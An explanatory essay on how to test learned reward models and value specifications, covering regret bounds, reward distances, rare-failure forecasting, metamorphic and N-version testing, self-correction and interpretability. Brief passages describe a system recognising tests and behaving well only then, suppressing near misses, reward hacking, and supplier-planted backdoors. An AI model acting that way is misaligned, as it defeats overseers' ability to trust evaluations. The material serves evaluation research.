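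To keep the chance of choosing a bad output below 1% in a single decision where the system compares $N$ outputs, the share of bad outputs must be below about $0.01/N$. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about $300N$ tests without a mistake. For $N = 10{,}000$, that is three million questions whose answers somebody has to know.

This is a pessimistic case, because most scoring errors don't put a bad output at the very top. If a value object underrates one good answer, the system will usually find another almost as good. Search amplifies only overrating, and only when the overrated output scores higher than the best sound alternative. But a test that counts mistakes gives both kinds of error the same weight.

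### When low error guarantees low regret

According to *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary test set can show only that a learned reward is accurate on one distribution of cases, but optimisation moves the system to another. A short calculation shows when this shift makes the test results useless.

Let $D(x)$ be the probability that the tester draws outcome $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the scoring error over such draws. Suppose the truly best outcome is $a$, but the value object gives its highest score to $b$. The regret can't exceed the error on $a$ plus the error on $b$, since those two errors together must account for the wrong choice. If every outcome has at least a probability $d$ of appearing in the test, these two errors contribute at least $d$ times their sum to the average. Therefore

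$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{d}$$

If a tester draws the first section's 1,000 plans with equal probability, the average error is only $62/1{,}000 = 0.062$, because every score is correct except the disaster's, which is 62 points too high. The bound on regret is still $0.062 \times 1{,}000 = 62$, close to the actual regret of 60.

A low enough test error guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on $d$, the probability that the test draws the rarest outcome the system could choose. For $10^{300}$ texts, $d$ is at most $10^{-300}$, and no achievable error would be small enough. A tester can't avoid this by choosing a different distribution, because making one outcome more likely to appear makes others less likely.

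No real system searches every possible text, so a more useful bound is available. Best-of-$n$ sampling makes any given output at most $n$ times as likely as it was before selection, so the average error on the chosen output is at most $n$ times the average error in the test. With ten random plans, that is at most 0.62 points. The guarantee requires the tester to sample from the same language model that the selection will use, and it weakens in proportion to $n$. Developers who limit how far a system can optimise therefore also make their test results more informative.

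*RewardBench 2* (2025) presents a set of test questions for reward models and compares 113 models' scores on it with their performance in use. The scores strongly predicted how well each model performed in best-of-n sampling. Results in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the language model being trained came from the same family.

In reinforcement learning, the language model changes as it trains, and its outputs may become unlike any in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead for this reason. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a case where it did. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much a language model improved when it trained on the reward model. The "true" reward in these experiments was another reward model, though a check with a GPT model as judge gave similar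 results. A high score on somebody else's test questions is therefore weak evidence about a particular training run, though the negative correlation doesn't mean that developers should prefer inaccurate reward models.

### Measuring the distance from the true values

One could try to measure how far a whole value object is from the true one, instead of testing it on samples. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how the obvious alternative, training a system on the learned reward and watching what it does, can mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. In the test the robot goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

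Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions directly. It first removes differences that can't affect behaviour. For example, a reward function might add 5 points whenever a robot enters the kitchen and subtract 5 whenever it leaves. The robot gains nothing by going in and out, so this "shaping" does not change which behaviour is best. EPIC then takes a sample of transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned-up rewards. The distance is

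$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.1 for a correlation of 0.98, and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. It ignores scale, so the distance between a reward function and twice that function is 0.

The EPIC distance $D$ bounds the regret, provided the sample covers the transitions that the trained system will make. The regret is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2 D/(1-\gamma)$, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true reward and $K$ measures how badly the sample under-represents those transitions. For a uniform sample of a world with 100 states and four actions, $K$ can be as high as 40,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of size 1, guaranteeing a regret below 1 could then require a distance below 0.00000016.

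Researchers disagree about which transitions to include. EPIC's designers included some that are impossible in the training world, because they might become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function was not trained on anything like those transitions, so its scores there are inaccurate and distort the distance. The paper's proposed remedy, DARD, uses knowledge of how the world responds to actions. Leaving out unfamiliar transitions gives a less distorted measurement of the reward function on familiar ones, but it also leaves out the cases where the learned function is most likely to be wrong.

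Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC on other grounds. Its bound compares the loss with the overall size of the reward, when what matters is how much was at stake. If the best and worst policies differ by only 1.1 points, losing 1 point is a near-total failure, however large the individual rewards are. They propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which also remove shaping and scale but take the world's dynamics into account. They prove that there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

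$$L \cdot d \;\le\; \frac{\text{worst-case regret}}{\text{best policy's value} - \text{worst policy's value}} \;\le\; U \cdot d$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, at least in worlds with finitely many states and actions. In the version that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike, 1 means that they rank them in roughly opposite order, and almost all pairs are close to 0.5.

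In small random worlds, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with actual regret over 49,152 pairs of reward functions, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. The results were less reassuring for a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples because the arm's states vary continuously. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions that should have been at distance 0, and 1.71 for a reversed reward. The estimates ranked these cases correctly, but putting a figure like 0.90 into the formula would not give a useful guarantee.

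All these measures need the true reward function for comparison, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models built by different methods and trusting the largest cluster of similar models, since several methods arrived at them. That would help against an isolated bug, but not if every method learned from the same careless labeller.

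### Looking for failures and forecasting them

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. Developers can speed up the process by searching for failures deliberately, or by looking for near misses and extrapolating from them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model responds to it with some unwanted behaviour. A normal test records only whether an answer was acceptable. A model might refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas nearly every time and still have a one-in-a-million chance of providing them.

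The riskiest queries followed a pattern. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample, using $-\log(-\log p)$ as the measure of risk, because extreme value theory predicts a straight line for many distributions.

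The method was tested on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. It also forecast well how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not reflect what a model would do in an open-ended task.

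These results show that a clean test can contain more information than the rule of three uses. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, because checking them against billions of queries would have been too expensive. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A mismatch between the two seems to explain most of the error in OpenAI's later forecast for calculator hacking.

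Jones and colleagues studied the behaviour of language models, not reward models, but a tester could adapt the idea by recording how close each bad output comes to outscoring a good one. That would work for faults that grow gradually, such as a slight preference for flattery. It would fail for faults that produce no near misses, as with the 1,000 plans, where nothing about the other 999 hints at the disaster.

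A tester can search for failures deliberately, without relying on near misses. The tester can have one model generate thousands of attempts to provoke a failure, or optimise the wording of a query until something goes wrong. The tester can also train a system on the reward and read its outputs, which is where the damage would occur. OpenAI's researchers found the copying this way in 2019.

According to Jones and colleagues, a search may find failures too contrived to occur in practice, and it may miss real ones because it covers the wrong places or ends too early. The first problem is less serious for value objects, since a powerful optimiser may well reach a contrived outcome. The second is more serious, because the tester's search has to be at least as thorough as the optimiser's. If a developer checks a reward model by taking the best of 1,000 outputs and then deploys it in a system that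 compares 100,000, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has a 90% chance of being missed in the check and will almost certainly appear in use. Jones and colleagues also combined forecasting with search, using forecasts to decide whether a cheap model or a more expensive one would find the worst query for the same money. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the difference was large, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

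### Tests that a system can recognise

All of these calculations treat test questions and real uses as draws from the same pool. They fail if the object responds differently to tests, which can happen without any intent. For example, if benchmark questions leak into a reward model's training data, the model may learn the right scores for those questions and nothing about similar ones.

A more capable system could also work out that someone is testing it. This matters most where the value specification is a written constitution that a language model interprets, or where the tester questions the system that will act on the values. In the grey-cell example, a robot that knew the person's weights could answer both questions correctly whatever its own weights were. The certificate therefore depends on the robot answering according to its own reward function.

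Suppose a system recognises 90% of test questions, deliberately answers those correctly, and never mistakes a real use for a test. Of 3,000 clean answers, only about 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the rule of three gives a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every question, no number of such answers gives a bound. Forecasting would also fail, because a system that suppresses a behaviour during tests would suppress the near misses too.

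Making the tests harder to recognise helps. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations does this to some extent, because the questions came from real users. But to correct the bound, a tester would need to know what share of the questions the system had recognised, and they can't infer that from correct answers alone.

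## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

The tests in the previous section all needed someone who knew the right answers. Software engineers often have to work without such a person. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't know. The first program to compute the billionth digit of π was non-testable because nobody had a list of digits to compare its output with, and a program that computed CEV would be non-testable too.

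Engineers call this the *oracle problem*. Barr and colleagues compare practical tests with an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict. A test is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, and *sound* if it accepts only what is correct. A tester who knows no right answers can still build tests that are roughly complete, because a correct value object should have certain properties whatever its scores are. Failing such a test is a sign that something is wrong. Passing is stronger evidence of correctness when fewer wrong objects would also pass.

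### Looking for contradictions

Suppose a value object compares ten possible outcomes two at a time. There are 45 pairs, so there are $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, possible sets of answers. A set without contradictions ranks the outcomes in order, and there are only $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders. Checking for contradictions therefore eliminates all but about one in 10 million sets of answers.

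Checking for cycles in preferences is a good way to detect noise. Three comparisons among three outcomes can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse). Random answers would therefore produce cycles in about a quarter of all triples, and the chance of finding none in 20 separate triples would be only 0.3%.

However, all 3,628,800 orders pass, including the exact reverse of the right one. Let $U$ be a coherent value object, and let $-U$ be the same object with every score multiplied by −1. Whenever $U$ puts A above B, $-U$ puts B above A. If $U$ ranks A over B over C, then $-U$ ranks C over B over A, which is also a ranking without cycles. Coherence usually includes a rule about gambles as well. A gamble $g$ that gives A with probability $p$ and otherwise gives B should be worth the weighted average of the two:

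$$U(g) = p\,U(A) + (1-p)\,U(B)$$

Multiplying both sides by −1 gives

$$-U(g) = p\,(-U(A)) + (1-p)\,(-U(B))$$

which is the same rule for $-U$. So $-U$ passes every one of these checks that $U$ passes, and OpenAI's reversed sign of 2019 would have passed them too. The rule "the longer answer is better" is also perfectly coherent, and so is a steady preference for praise. For the same reason, the coherence that researchers have measured in language models' own choices does not show that the choices are good.

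When a language model reads a constitution and picks the better of two answers, nothing forces its picks to be consistent. A tester can therefore search them for cycles, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This search is uninformative for an ordinary reward model, because scores can't form a cycle. But a tester can check whether a reward model's score for a described coin toss between two outcomes falls between its scores for the outcomes themselves.

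We can also check the training data for cycles. A rater who clicks at random will produce them, though one who always picks the longer answer won't. But cycles in the data are not always errors. The pizza eater in the first section had cyclic preferences, and a group can have them even when none of its members does. If three friends rank three films ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

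Coherence is most useful when combined with a few known answers. If the object ranks ten outcomes, and the person's preferences are also free of cycles, a tester can confirm the whole ranking by asking the person about the nine neighbouring pairs instead of all 45. The 1,000 plans in the first section would require 999 answers instead of 499,500. A single known answer is enough to show that a ranking is completely reversed.

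### Changing what should not matter

A tester who can't say what score a text deserves may still know that two texts deserve the same score. *Metamorphic testing* checks such relations between several runs of the same program. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program meant to compute $e^x$. Few people know the value of $e^{0.3}$ to ten decimal places, but $e^{0.3} \times e^{-0.3}$ must be 1, so the tester runs the program on 0.3 and −0.3, multiplies the results, and checks that the product is 1. A program would also pass if it computed $2^x$, always returned 1, or computed $e^{-x}$ because of a sign error.

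A tester can check a reward model by rewording an answer without changing its meaning and comparing the two scores. If two equally good answers to the same prompt get 7.0 and 5.2, at least one score is wrong by 0.9 or more, whatever the right score is. The test gives a minimum for the error but no maximum, because two equal scores can be equally wrong.

*reWordBench* (2025), a set of such tests from Meta, changes the inputs to reward models in ways that preserve either their meaning or the ranking of the answers. The original comparisons have known answers, so it can measure the models' accuracy before and after the changes. The best reward models lost a substantial amount of accuracy even after minor changes, and some fell significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that simply could not use the meaning of the changed input would score about 50%, so one that scores well below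 that must be responding to the change itself in a way that favours the worse answer.

The same researchers then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On one hard subset of questions, this roughly halved the accuracy lost to rewording. (For example, a drop from 80% to 60% would become a drop from 80% to about 70%.) The model also became more robust to kinds of change it had not been trained on, which suggests that it learned more than how to handle paraphrases. Still, once a developer trains a model on a relation, passing a test of that relation is weaker evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

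The order in which two responses are shown also should not affect which one is judged better. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to compare two responses eight times in each order, and took the majority verdict. This cancels a preference for whichever response comes first, but not a preference for the longer one, because changing the order doesn't change the length.

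Metamorphic tests need no human answers, so a tester can run them as fast as the hardware allows, which reduces the optimiser's advantage. If a million reworded pairs show no discrepancy, then by the rule of three, the discrepancy rate for rewordings of that kind is below three in a million, with 95% confidence. The tester can also search for the rewording that changes the score most, as an optimiser would.

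The tests can even catch theory errors, if someone can say what ought to be irrelevant. In the café example, the reward model learned to favour praise because the man was fond of his plan. A tester could submit the same plan with a note that it belongs to a stranger. The rent exceeds the revenue either way, so the ranking of the two answers should not change. Similarly, replacing "goblin" with "clerk" in a metaphor should hardly affect the score. A large change would have quickly exposed OpenAI's goblin problem, but only if someone had thought to test that word. Barr and colleagues call the automatic discovery of such relations the biggest challenge in the field, and people still work out most of them by hand.

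A relation that specifies which way a score should change can detect a reversed sign. One that only requires two scores to be equal can't, since equal scores stay equal when both change sign. Barr and colleagues describe a test of search engines in which a broader search should never return fewer pages than a narrower one. For values, a tester could take a description of an accident and add that one more person escaped unhurt. The score should go up, but with a reversed sign it goes down. This test relies on the tester supplying a value judgement that almost everyone is sure of. A value object that deliberately went against that judgement, because its extrapolation had found a reason to, would also fail.

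People can also disagree about which changes are irrelevant. Rewording should not change the worth of a legal opinion, but it might change the worth of a letter of condolence. In OpenAI's 2019 project, labellers judged how cheerful a passage was, so its wording was what they were judging.

### Building it more than once

If no oracle exists, engineers can build a second program for the same task and compare the two programs' outputs. Barr and colleagues call the second program a *pseudo-oracle*. In *N-version programming*, the system takes a majority vote among three or more versions. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million.

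In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It produced 241 yes-or-no results for each input, and a single wrong one counted as a failure. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

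Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the test. When the researchers asked which parts were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

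Some of the method's supporters disputed the result. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, and that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested their own programs for independence, and that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that the versions could hardly differ. The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but it cites a NASA study of 20 programs that is hard to dismiss. The study used a development method close to the critics' own and had one of the critics on its team, and it also found that failures were not independent.

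Neither side's data show that voting is useless. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average 700 times in a million tests, and a group of three failed about 40 times, so voting made the system roughly 17 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, the group would have failed about 1.5 times, an improvement of several hundred times. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't establish independence at very high levels of reliability, because that would take the same impractical amount of testing that the second program was supposed to save.

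In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They generated 69 programs with 23 language models in three programming languages. Of the 48 that passed the entrance test, 27 never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Most of the shared failures had one cause. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

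Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but the worst group failed only 419 times, because the other two members could outvote a fault found in only one program. When two members had made the same mistake about the circle, the group made it too. On average, groups failed about a third as often as single programs.

### Several reward models at once

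Machine learning makes it easy to build many versions of a value object. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in the random numbers used in training, and then turned each into five reward models, again varying only the random numbers.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on comparisons held back from training. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences appeared when outputs were optimised to score well. When two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models built from the same language model agreed more and tended to overrate the same outputs. Reinforcement learning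 increased the disagreement further.

A combined score can make use of these disagreements. Suppose five reward models each give a sound answer 1 point, and give an off-topic answer 4, 0, 0, −1 and −1. The first model alone would rank the off-topic answer higher, but the median of that answer's scores is 0, so the group ranks the sound answer higher. The scores must be on a common scale for this to work. Training lets each model add any constant to its scores for a given prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term that pulls the scores towards zero. In their experiments, groups did better than single models, and groups built from different language models did better than groups that shared one.

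If all five models give the off-topic answer 4 points, no way of combining their scores will correct the error. This happened with several faults. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. All the reward models for a task had learned from the same data, so a fault in the data would tend to affect them all in the same way. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing power that groups of models need. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), one approach gives a single shared network several output layers. But if a shared starting point already made Eisenstein's models overrate the same outputs, sharing most of the network will probably make this worse.

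Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different developers. A model that marks another's answers will therefore accept the mistakes they share, and Kim and colleagues found that such judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves.

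In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes gave no way to tell which one.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading companies' models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among people, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If $n$ forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with no common bias and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

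$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.77$, three models reduce the error by 8%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 12%. With $\rho = 0.2$, three forecasters reduce it by 32%, and a large crowd could reduce it by 55%.

These studies could measure shared errors because their questions had known answers. With values, a tester can measure only how often the objects agree, and they could agree because they are all right or because they share a mistake. Disagreement is more informative because it means at least one object is wrong. An outcome that only one of five objects rates highly, for example, is worth having a person review.

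Rebuilding catches code errors best, especially mistakes that only one programmer would make. It catches data corruption only if the versions learn from separately collected data. It will not catch a theory error if every team works from the same theory, as Knight and Leveson's students worked from the same specification. Teams computing CEV could start from different theories and evidence, for example with one using brain readouts and another using people's choices. But if their results differed, nobody would know whether one team had made a mistake or the theories defined "what people want" differently.

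### Functions that can check and repair themselves

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to use a program to test itself and correct its own wrong answers, if the function it should compute has the right mathematical structure.

Suppose a program $f$ should multiply by 7 in arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits. It should turn 12 into 84, and 30 into 10 (because 7 × 30 = 210). The program is right on 99 of the 100 possible inputs, but a bug makes it turn 12 into 50.

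Multiplication by a fixed number is *linear*, which here means that for all inputs $x$ and $y$

$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y)$$

The tester picks $x$ and $y$ at random and checks whether the program's outputs for them add up to its output for $x + y$. For 5 and 7, the program gives 35 and 49, which add up to 84. It gives 50 for 12, so the test fails. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 295 expose the bug. Trying 100 random pairs finds it 95% of the time, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for any input.

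Suppose the test fails on a share $\delta$ of all pairs. As long as $\delta$ is below 1/6, $f$ must agree with some linear function on all but at most $2\delta$ of its inputs. To see where the $2\delta$ comes from, let $g(x)$ be the most common value of $f(x+r) - f(r)$ over all choices of $r$. If $f(x)$ differs from $g(x)$, then $f(x+r) - f(r)$ differs from $f(x)$ for at least half of the choices of $r$, and each of those is a failed test. At most a share $2\delta$ of inputs can have that many failures without pushing the overall rate above $\delta$. A longer argument shows that $g$ is linear. In the example $\delta$ is 2.95%, so the program is wrong on at most 5.9% of inputs, if $g$ is the function it should compute. (The true figure is 1%.)

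The same idea repairs the answer. To find the value at 12, pick a random $r$ and compute

$$f(12+r) - f(r)$$

With $r = 30$, this is $f(42) - f(30) = 94 - 10 = 84$, which is correct. The result is wrong only if one of the two calls hits the faulty input, which happens for $r = 0$ and $r = 12$. If $f$ is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the correction fails with a probability of at most $2\varepsilon$, because each call lands on a uniformly random input. Repeating the correction with new values of $r$ and taking the most common answer makes the probability of failure as small as one likes, provided $\varepsilon$ is small.

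The bound holds for every input, including one that an optimiser chose because the program is wrong there. The optimiser picks $x$, but the correction runs the program only on $x + r$ and $r$, which nobody can choose in advance. If the 1,000 plans had this structure, the correction would replace the disaster's score of 12 with its true value of −50 at least 99.8% of the time.

The test shows only that the program is close to *some* linear function. A program that multiplied by −7 would pass every time, and the correction would return 16 for an input of 12 (−84 wraps around to 16). All 100 possible multipliers pass, but one known answer is enough to identify the right one, because only one multiplier turns 1 into 7. Like a coherence check, self-testing can greatly reduce the number of known answers needed, but it cannot eliminate the need for them.

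Using the method on a value object would require a way to "add" any outcome to a random one so that the sum is also an outcome and is as random as the one added. It would also require knowing that the true values follow the addition rule. Neither requirement is met for texts or for futures. Values are often not additive. For example, a left shoe and a right shoe are worth more as a pair than the sum of their separate values. The last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum, so it would pass a linearity test, but only because its builders made it linear.

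Parts of a specification might be testable even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, if it defines a country's total harm as the sum of the harm in each district, a tester could check and correct the program that does the adding. That would still leave the harder question of how to score the harm in one district.

In 2024 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues extended this approach to machine learning. They considered a model whose untrustworthy supplier has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that appears only on inputs the supplier knows how to make. Earlier work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. Goldwasser's group proved that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without finding it or knowing whether it exists. If the right answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, the user computes each answer from the model's responses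 at randomly chosen points, much as in the multiplication example. Another method rebuilds the whole function if a few simple patterns account for much of the right answers. Both methods query the model without examining its parameters.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the right answers and requires comparatively little of the model, which an attacker may have built. For a value object, the assumption would be that what people value follows a simple, known mathematical form. Someone would have to establish this from evidence about people, because a value object can fit such a form exactly and still have the wrong values.

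## Can errors be found by looking inside the object?

A developer who has a reward model's file can record every number the network computes on the way to a score, and can score inputs far more systematically than a test set allows. *Interpretability* is the field that uses such methods to describe what a network has learned. If these methods reveal the rule behind the scores, a person can judge the rule without knowing the right score for every outcome.

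A value object may also be easier to understand than the system that acts on it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) illustrates this with an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives you through an unfamiliar city to the airport. You can't predict any of the turns, but you know where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect AI systems' ways of achieving goals to become much more complicated, while human goals, which they don't think are simple, stay about as complicated as they are now.

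### Reading a small reward function

Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function on a simple game in which an agent moves around an 11 × 11 grid towards a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned function receives two greyscale images, from before and after each move. Its outputs closely matched the true reward in this game, so it would have done well on held-back examples.

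The researchers then computed a *saliency map*, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. For a pixel $x_i$, this sensitivity is the size of the derivative $\partial R/\partial x_i$. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.02, the derivative is 2. The map showed that the function was sensitive almost entirely to the later image. This was surprising because an agent standing on the goal hides it, so only the earlier image shows that a goal was there.

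Michaud and colleagues guessed that the function returned 1 whenever no goal was visible in the later image. They tested this with handmade images that would never occur in the game. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1, as it would be if the agent had reached it. When they put a goal in each corner and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0. With many goals on the grid, it was strongly negative. The function had learned to penalise visible goals, which in the original game amounts to rewarding arrival. If some object in the game deleted all the goals, this reward would lead the agent to that object.

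Yet in a game with two goals, an agent trained on the faulty function did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal scored about 0 and everything else scored slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The map had helped find a real fault but didn't show whether the fault mattered. Saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important, but doubling every reward has no effect on behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes can change it completely.

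The same thing happened with Seaquest, an Atari game. When the researchers blurred parts of the screen, they found that the learned reward depended mainly on the points counter. (In Breakout it depended on the ball, because that game's counter updates one step too late to be useful.) Removing the counter made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

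An inspector can notice that the reward depends on the points counter with only an opinion about what it should depend on. But Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security, because the methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to. Their case was also easy, because they trained on the true reward rather than human judgements, and they still got functions that followed the wrong rule.

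### Scoring every one-word answer

A very small part of what a reward model does can be inspected completely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every possible one-token answer by going through each model's entire vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

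Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One put "LOVE" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other put "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and the second model ranked "homosexuals" second from last in its whole vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to penalise the words themselves because they appear mostly in the rejected answers of safety training data. Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty of a leading benchmark, but this had not prevented such scores.

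The researchers also compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick the better of two things. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ was 0.29 between the website and a model (agreement on about 65% of pairs) and 0.55 between two models (about 78%). Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591st. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words, so a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong, but an inspector can use gaps this large to decide where to look.

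Complete search quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. At 10,000 scores a second, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes 13 seconds for one-token answers, 19 days for two-token answers and about 6,600 years for three-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from some text and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's derivatives to choose promising swaps. On the same question, one model's best single token scored 4.6. The algorithm found that "LIFE", with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it, scored 9.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large predicts that people would prefer the longer answer 99% of the time. Asterisks often mark bold type, so the model may give much higher scores to formatted text, which one-token answers could not show.

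### Finding which features raise a score

Instead of searching, an inspector can take a large sample of longer texts and work out which features raise the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a reward model with 435 million parameters, using 160,800 pairs of dialogues in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful one. A version of GPT-4 labelled each dialogue for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the model was supposed to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were things it might have learned by accident. The researchers then fitted the equation

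$$r = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \text{error}$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not. Each prompt has its own constant $\alpha_i$ to account for the arbitrary constant that training can add to its scores. The number $\beta_\tau$ is how many points the feature adds if the other listed features stay the same.

Harmlessness added 2.09 points, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2, and eloquence added 0.81. In an earlier version of the model, which had not been trained on these dialogues, harmlessness subtracted 0.85 points and eloquence added 1.40. A reversed sign would be obvious in such a table, since harmlessness would have a large negative number. The table could also reveal the theory error in the café example if one of the features was praise for the user's plan.

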